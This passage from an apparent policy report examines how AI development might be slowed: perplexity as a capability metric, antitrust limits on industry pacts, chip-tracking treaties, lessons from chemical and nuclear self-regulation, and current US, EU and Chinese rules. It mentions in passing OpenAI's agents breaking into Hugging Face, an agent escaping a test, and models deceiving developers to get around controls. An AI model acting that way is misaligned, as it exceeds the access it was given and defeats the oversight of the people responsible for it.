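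log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely options. Better predictions give a lower score.

OpenAI published some of its own figures, measured on text from its internal code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the log-perplexities. The last column shows the converted values, which assume natural logarithms.

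| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A recent OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems, and it began to get solutions after moving to the model at 0.76. Pachocki argues that surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity can give early notice of them before anyone has designed a test for them. He does not know which abilities will come next. Any such warning would also be an extrapolation from a few models at one company.

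Perplexity has one advantage over benchmarks. A company can train a model to do well on a known test, but it is hard to predict fresh text better without learning more about what the text describes. OpenAI's figures also come from material it kept out of training, but because that material is secret, nobody else can repeat the measurement.

### Comparing models that split text differently

Two models can predict a text equally well and still have different scores, because perplexity is an average per token and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and another into 130, and both give the whole passage the same probability, with a total loss of 91. The first has a log-perplexity of 91/100, or 0.91, which is GPT-4's score. The second has 91/130, or 0.70, which is inside Pachocki's danger window.

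Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A simple limit on perplexity per token would therefore stop Anthropic first, even if its models were no better. Several OpenAI researchers replied that adjusting for this is easy and that Pachocki had not suggested a specific formula.

The adjustment is simple. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* multiplies a model's log-perplexity by its own token count to get the total loss, which can then be divided by a token count that is the same for every model. In the example, 0.70 × 130 / 100 gives 0.91 again. All the companies would still have to test their models on the same text, one that none of them had used in training.

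Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Pachocki listed several himself, according to Mint's *Explained*. The most important for a limit is that perplexity does not reflect improvements made after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models that reason at length before they answer are far more capable, but the reasoning does not lower their perplexity, so a company could stay under the limit and keep making its models more dangerous.

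Some text is impossible to predict, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where that floor is either. As models get closer to it, Pachocki expects smaller drops in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence. A perplexity limit set slightly too low could then allow a very large jump in intelligence.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity can favour a less accurate model if it is more confident. Suppose two models each choose between two options ten times. The cautious model picks correctly every time, giving the right answer a probability of 60%, so its log-perplexity is 0.51. The confident model gives the right answer a probability of 99% nine times and 10% once. It makes one mistake, yet its log-perplexity is 0.24, which is a better score because lower is better.

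In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman adds that a developer could deliberately worsen a model's perplexity without losing the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this is possible but thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power, because companies that stop at a capability limit can keep improving their methods and then advance suddenly once the limit is lifted.

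OpenAI's experience supports the worry that restricting some models diverts effort to others. When it moved GPT-6 Astra to more secure systems in August, the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% within a week. The power assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the reduction, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI was trying to limit the risks of one model, not its total research, so the shift did not defeat its purpose. But an agreement that restricted only the most capable models could cause the same shift across the industry.

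### What OpenAI wants and what its rivals have accepted

A week after Pachocki's post, OpenAI included his idea in a broader proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Its first principle is to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though the limits can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Its second is that companies should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model.

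The first principle goes further than most safety policies because it would apply even to an AI that did exactly what its makers intended. OpenAI reasons that something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Such a limit could take into account how well the rest of society is keeping up, which Pachocki's monitoring milestone would not. OpenAI has not said how anyone would measure that.

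The post complains that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and it mentions the competitive disadvantage of the company's September pause. It does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. In terms of the two-company example, OpenAI has suggested a way to define cheating but has not specified *d* or *F*.

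Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the two plans differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI's relies on an agreement between companies, while Amodei's relies on the law. This is partly a difference of emphasis, since Pachocki wrote in September that he wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety standards.

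Other companies have encouraged restraint more than they have committed to it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both supported Amodei's first essay. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That approach would leave out almost all of the second step of Amodei's plan. After Pachocki proposed common limits, Reuters reported no response from any other lab, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

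### Would an agreement be legal?

Even if all the companies wanted to slow down, agreeing to do so might break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit how much competitors produce, and a joint promise not to build better models looks much like one.

AI companies that agree to hold back may break US antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In a 1978 case, a professional society of engineers defended its rule against members competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI companies could argue that a safety standard is different from a ban on bidding, and American courts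 do allow many industry standards. A common test for dangerous capabilities would be much easier to defend than an agreement to limit progress.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the legal problem in June, after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated and verified pause. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that his plan includes an antitrust waiver.

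Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission would help to police such an agreement, has warned that a request for an exemption could look like "moat digging". The American Conservative predicts an AI cartel, in which heavy rules shut out new companies that can't afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects that Anthropic is currently winning the race. The leader has an obvious interest in a slowdown that keeps every competitor in its current position.

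Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly answers this objection, because a start-up would face no new rules until it approached the frontier. But it would then have to comply with requirements that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped to write, with far less money than they have. An antitrust exemption would be safer for competition if it covered only specific safety limits, expired after a fixed time and left companies free to compete on price. Regulators would also need to see what the companies discussed.

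Companies can avoid the antitrust problem by asking for a law instead of making a deal. American antitrust law generally allows competitors to petition the government together, and a legislature can slow them all down without any agreement between them. In July 2026, AI company employees did something similar in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to pace AI development, and Pachocki signed it, according to The Next Web. The letter can't bind any employer, but it makes it harder for a company to claim that only outsiders are worried.

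### Could states agree?

A law in one country can't restrain companies in another. The payoff example applies to governments too, except that no higher authority can fine them. If the United States and China agreed to hold back, they would have to punish each other's violations, for instance by ending their own restraint or cutting off trade.

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the payoff example, this belief raises the value of racing alone. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the expected penalty would have to exceed 7 instead of 1.

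Fear of a disaster has the opposite effect. Suppose both governments believed that an uncontrolled AI could ruin the winner as well, so that racing alone was worth only 2. Each would then prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. With the other payoffs unchanged, a government that puts the chance of its rival holding back at *x* expects 3*x* from holding back and 2*x* + (1 − *x*) from racing, so holding back is better when *x* exceeds one half. An agreement would then depend on trust and good inspection, and wouldn't need penalties.

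A preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, explores such cases. The New Indian Express describes four outcomes of its two-player race:

- In "Safe Harmony", both sides pause.
- In "Preemption", both sides race.
- In "Trust", both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the other side uses the opportunity to catch up.

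The newspaper considers Amodei's plan a response to Subversion. He wants the United States to slow down while using chip export controls to stop China from catching up. In the preprint, however, Subversion ends when the side that is behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Information about accidents might therefore make an agreement more likely than the controls would, although the controls could still give the leader more time if no agreement is possible.

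Export controls also make the American offer look self-serving to Beijing. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global decisions about the technology. Chinese officials have reason to be wary of a slowdown that would leave the United States permanently ahead.

The two governments have at least begun to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel does not limit what either side builds, but it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack and spread the kind of knowledge that the preprint suggests would help.

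Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compares to SALT, the Cold War agreements that limited American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions. Governments have often limited their promises to what they can check. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were much harder to detect from a distance.

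### A treaty that counts chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty based on the fact that computer chips are easier to count than improvements in AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of calculations anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, but people could still use existing AI.

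Tracking chips works because the size of a training run depends on how many chips a developer has and how long it uses them. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, running at 40% of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days. With 100 hidden chips of the same kind, a developer would need about 27 years to do the same. Inspectors can therefore miss a few small groups of chips without missing a large training run.

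This protection weakens as training methods improve. Mosaic claimed that the cost of matching GPT-3 fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. If training efficiency rose at that rate, then after four years the 100 hidden chips could produce an equally capable model in about 95 days. Because governments would have to keep lowering the limit and finding smaller groups of chips, the draft restricts research as well as computing.

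The restriction on research is the hardest part to enforce. A new training method can begin as a few pages of mathematics, and inspectors would have to decide which work is dangerous and let the rest continue. Governments would also have to interfere in private research more than many citizens would accept, even if those citizens supported limits on data centres.

Chips are also hard to track, because companies have already sold large numbers of them and nobody has a complete list of where they are. Inspectors checking what a chip was doing might also learn military or commercial secrets, so neither government would readily let the other's inspectors in. Special hardware could confirm that a chip was being used within the rules without revealing what it was computing, but countries would have to trust whoever designed that hardware.

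Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though advances in AI could make it less effective. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki have called for something less drastic, an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. Such a body would still need to know who owns the chips and what the chips are used to train, so governments could usefully start building a register of chips before they agree on any limit.

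## What happened when other industries regulated themselves?

An agreement to hold back needs someone to detect violations and penalize them. The American chemical and nuclear industries both tried to regulate themselves after disasters turned the public against them, but they gave their enforcers very different powers. Researchers have studied the results for decades, so there is a longer record of self-regulation in these industries than in AI.

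### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for other companies' mistakes.

The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't set an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

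Companies assessed their own progress each year. The association's policy was to expel any member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Such a programme could still work, because chief executives may be ashamed to report poor results to their peers, and companies can learn from each other how to cut pollution more cheaply. But if outsiders can't tell which members are making an effort, a company with dirty plants can join to improve its reputation without changing anything.

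### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested these possibilities with the reports that US factories have to file on their toxic releases. Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and industry.

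Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, but that test relied on only the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study therefore provides no evidence that the programme reduced pollution, and only weak evidence that it slowed the reduction.

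Meanwhile, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, the average annual reduction grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. Perhaps the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it.

Companies choose whether to join, which complicates any comparison between members and non-members. If companies join because they find pollution hard to reduce, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant,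 although nothing there has changed.

"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to estimate the effect of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out more than three years of progress. The method assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread between places such as New Jersey and Louisiana. If it does, the estimate understates the increase, which strengthens the finding that membership raised pollution.

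The size of the effect is less certain. An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee, but only in some of its analyses. Neither version of the study found that membership reduced pollution on average.

### Why accidents may have been different

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

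Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The favourable result appears only after adjusting for the kinds of company that joined. The adjustment uses the share of a company's toxic releases that the Clean Air Act already required it to control. A high share makes joining cheaper, but the economists argue that it has little effect on accidents, since cleaning exhaust gases doesn't prevent tank explosions.

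The table shows their estimates for members' plants, which come from the slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Without Responsible Care | With Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Accidents linked to process safety or to the programme's codes | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

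The first row shows a 69% fall. However, in the column without Responsible Care, the second row has a higher rate than the first. That is impossible, because the first row includes every accident in the second, so at least one of those estimates is badly off. The reductions in the first two rows are significant only at the 10% level, and the reduction in fatal accidents is not significant. When the economists matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care may well have prevented some accidents, but 69% is probably too high.

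Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast with pollution by comparing what a company pays with what it gains. An accident can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent accidents by focusing more on safety. Workers cooperate because they are at risk themselves. Reducing pollution, however, takes new equipment. Since the law did not restrict some of the pollutants, a company could spend a lot on cutting them and get little in return. The programme seems to have worked best where companies already had good reasons to act.

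### What compulsory certification changed

For years, outsiders had little way to check what members were doing. In 1992, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, phoned 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to disclose. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and only 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other chemical companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated their test two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

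The association then made independent certification compulsory from 2005. If weak checking had been the main problem, certification should have improved members' results. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

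One likely reason is that the certifiers examined management practices, not emissions, so a company could pass without polluting any less. This can't be the whole explanation, because plants certified to ISO 14001, another management standard, did improve their environmental performance in studies cited in the 2014 paper by Li and colleagues. But those plants had sought certification voluntarily, while Responsible Care required it of its members.

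The White House accord could run into the same problem, because the AI companies largely define the controls that their outside auditors will check.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry built a stronger system of self-regulation. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential inquiry criticised the people who ran nuclear plants for a lack of professionalism, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. The same year, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the plants fund.

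The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects every US nuclear plant. The blogger Devanney thinks it does this far better than the government because its inspectors have run plants themselves. INPO scores each plant and shares the scores privately with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face people who understand what the score means.

Reactor owners also have money at stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they all contribute to compensation if an accident at any plant costs more than its own insurance covers. Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Expulsion from INPO could therefore force a plant to close, whereas a company expelled from Responsible Care could have kept making chemicals.

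The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs up INPO. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. They quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the main evidence that self-regulation through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked. The title refers to the fact that one company's accident could ruin them all. Rees drew on well over 100 interviews, which help explain how the pressure on operators worked but can't reliably measure how much safer it made the plants. All the operators joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Some of the improvement may also be due to changes in plant design and operation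 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed after reviewing the Three Mile Island accident.

Some critics thought the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was too passive. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If the official was right, a regulator can come to rely so heavily on an industry's own inspectors that companies have little reason to fear it.

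INPO also benefited from government regulation that limited competition between electricity companies. Wolak and Taylor agree that INPO monitors plants thoroughly and gives them strong incentives to reduce risk. But they warn that structural changes in the electricity industry have created new conflicts between public safety and companies' finances.

### When do companies follow through?

The comparison between chemicals and nuclear power covers only two industries, which differ in many ways. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) looked for similar patterns in a larger group, using data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. It examined when a facility's commitment to police itself led to better compliance with the law.

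Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Regulators don't choose at random whom to watch, so the closely watched facilities may have differed in other ways too.

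Short and Toffel's finding about threats is compatible with King and Lenox's conclusion that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions, because the finding concerns why a company makes a promise, not what happens if the company breaks it. A company that signs under threat may only want the threat to go away. Regular inspections and a known penalty for cheating avoid this problem because they continue after the company has signed.

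Self-regulation seems to work worst on poor compliers, the companies that most need to change. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, argues that most companies may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the minority of free riders to comply as well. AI companies already differ widely in how well they comply, as their scores on the 2023 White House commitments showed.

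### The case for self-regulation in AI

According to City Journal, law professor Aram Gavoor favours self-regulation partly because statutes go out of date. He also describes a cycle in which regulators first do too little and then attempt more than their agencies can manage. Recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced US agencies' power to interpret and enforce the law. If the industry wrote its own standards, Congress could later make them law, which would help it override conflicting state rules.

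City Journal adds that regulation has always arrived late, citing the creation of the US Federal Aviation Administration about 50 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. That overstates the delay, since a 1926 federal law already provided for licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft. Responsible Care also shows that the law can catch up with an industry's own rules. According to Li and colleagues, the association itself recognised by 2002 that this had happened in the United States.

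Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, sees voluntary commitments as a trial period in which companies find out which safeguards are practical before governments make them compulsory. His example is aviation, where airlines' voluntary practices later became the basis of federal rules. Voluntary practices can matter even before they become law, since courts often judge negligence by comparing a company's conduct with that of others in its industry. But Wildeford doubts there will be decades to go through this process with AI, and he expects that governments will have to step in sooner.

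Gavoor expects companies to police themselves to keep the government away, but if that works, they lose a reason to continue. If courts have weakened the agencies, AI companies also have less to fear from a regulator than nuclear operators had from the NRC. FINRA, the securities body that City Journal uses as its model, avoids this problem because brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them.

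### How far does the comparison hold for AI?

The experience of these industries suggests that self-regulation works best with few firms, a shared reputation, competent inspectors, real sanctions and a regulator that can step in. Frontier AI has few firms and, to some extent, a shared reputation. Six companies signed the White House accord, and City Journal describes how opposition to data centres has come to include people's anxieties about AI in general.

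But an AI company can also gain from a rival's accident by winning customers, which a power company with a local monopoly could not do. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic claimed that its own guardrails prevented such behaviour.

A shared reputation can also lead companies to improve their image instead of their conduct. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. The industry gained some protection even though the pollution studies indicate that the body's members were no cleaner than other companies.

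Some people, including those at METR, could act as inspectors for AI, but competition between companies makes their work harder. An INPO inspector could take a good idea from one nuclear plant to the next. An outside evaluator who did that at OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving away trade secrets, which is partly why the companies limit evaluators' access.

The clearest gap is that the accord has no sanctions. Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other, which was also one reason the chemical association was weak. Shared liability could help, because a company that had to pay for its rivals' accidents would want those rivals inspected, but AI developers have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act. The US government can act against a developer, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls to suspend access to two Anthropic models. But AI has no industry inspectorate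 like INPO whose findings could prompt such an order.

The contrast between accidents and pollution may help predict which AI risks companies will manage well by themselves. An agent that escapes from a test embarrasses its developer and can halt the developer's research, so the developer has good reasons to prevent escapes. A fall in hiring for junior jobs is more like pollution, since the harm falls on other people and the developer may even profit from the sales that cause it. Self-regulation will probably do much less to give junior workers time to adjust.

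AI is a harder case than either industry for two other reasons. First, INPO could cover the whole nuclear industry because every reactor operator in the United States needs a licence, but open-weight developers don't have to join anything. Second, a chemical company that stayed outside Responsible Care did not undo the efforts of its members, but open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, and one that can hack as well as a restricted model undoes much of the restriction.

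Second, AI's hazards change much faster. A reactor changes little between inspections, and a Responsible Care certificate is valid for three years. If METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can manage, kept growing as fast as it has since 2023, it would increase more than 300-fold in those three years. Inspectors would have to examine each new model and keep changing what they tested for.

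Both older industries also built their systems after a disaster had revealed the danger. Wildeford gives the example of a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. He worries that an AI disaster could be too large to allow a second chance.

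## What do binding rules require today, and do they slow anything down?

Most AI rules require developers to disclose what they are doing, and some also require them to test their models or hire auditors. Only a handful let an official stop a model. By comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which backed the nuclear industry's own inspectors, could shut down a reactor.

### American states make companies publish

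California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The 10,000 chips in the earlier treaty example would take about 290 days to reach that threshold.

All these developers must publish basic information about a new model when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk too, but the summaries about models they use internally go only to state officials.

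Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the law's definition, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. So OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, although a separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

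Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties, and a far smaller share for the largest. The law does not give the state power to delay or withdraw a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the law close to California's and removed that ban, the bill's only direct limit on releasing models.

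Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, before members of Congress published a draft federal law in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A Q&A from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the draft's sponsors, lists SB 315 and the California and New York laws as sources of federal standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers. The California and New York laws don't require outside audits, so the auditing standard presumably comes from Illinois.

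### Europe can order a recall

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models, tell companies that build on them what the models can do, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold. It then has to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can use the EU's code of practice to show that it complies.

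The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Where necessary, it can ask the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. That is harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's $1 million.

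The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so its power to withdraw a model is most useful after release. A recall would leave the model available outside the EU and couldn't remove downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The Act mostly doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a company could still speed up its research with unreleased models, as Anthropic has.

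### China checks before launch

China comes closest to a licensing system. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, providers need to register a chatbot before launching it, so officials can delay the launch by withholding registration.

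Regulators can also order a provider to suspend a service and can have foreign services blocked. The measures mostly rely on penalties in China's existing cybersecurity and data laws. They exempt companies and universities that develop AI without offering it to the public, so China, like Europe, leaves most research alone.

By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 generative AI services. The process evidently lets many services through, but the total doesn't show how many it delayed or refused. The process also checks for different dangers from those covered by Western laws on frontier AI. A 2024 technical standard called for providers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and the first risk it listed was content that violates "core socialist values". A model that refuses to discuss forbidden topics could pass even if it is very good at breaking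 into computers.

China has since added rules for human-like services, such as AI companions. The regulators' December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. It also called for a new security assessment once a service had a million registered users. Few other rules anywhere deal with emotional dependence on AI, a harm that American frontier laws don't cover.

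The table compares the rules whose details are clearest.

| | Disclosure | Testing or audit | Power to stop a model | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mostly public | Only as the company's own framework provides | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mostly public | Only as the company's own framework provides | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
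| EU AI Act | To the public, customers and regulators | Required for systemic risk | Withdrawal from the EU market | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| China's generative AI measures | Mostly to regulators | Required before launch for many public services | Refusal to register, or suspension | Set by other laws |

### A short enforcement record

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, California has been able to enforce SB 53 for eleven, and New York's duties have not begun. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Companies can leave room for this kind of defence when they write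 their own frameworks.

Regulators have sometimes acted faster under older laws than under laws written for AI. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks, until it had made changes that satisfied the regulator. This delayed Italian users' access, but the order concerned privacy and had little to do with what the model could do.

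The American government's most recent actions concern chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later, the department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of helping restricted chips reach China, and on six other firms in Southeast Asia.

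Chip controls can slow model training, which none of the laws in the table is designed to do. But they slow only foreign competitors, and the US government has applied them unevenly. According to records published in November, it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, although none had shipped by that date.

### A voluntary order with a 30-day window

The US has no federal law that specifically regulates frontier models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for examining models before release. This was his administration's first direct involvement in such testing, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Under the scheme, the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence, would run secret tests of the models' hacking ability.

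If a model does well enough on these tests, the government can designate it a "covered frontier model". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to plan for up to 30 days of government access before a release. According to California Insider, the government and the developer would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure. Project Glasswing already gave Anthropic's partners early access for a similar purpose.

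An earlier draft of the executive order proposed a 90-day window. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness. The window then shrank to 30 days. On the shortest estimates, open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, so the window now covers a quarter of that lag instead of most of it.

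Even the 30 days are optional. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the order expressly rules out requiring a licence or advance approval. Ten days after signing the order, the government took a much more forceful step against a model already on sale.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

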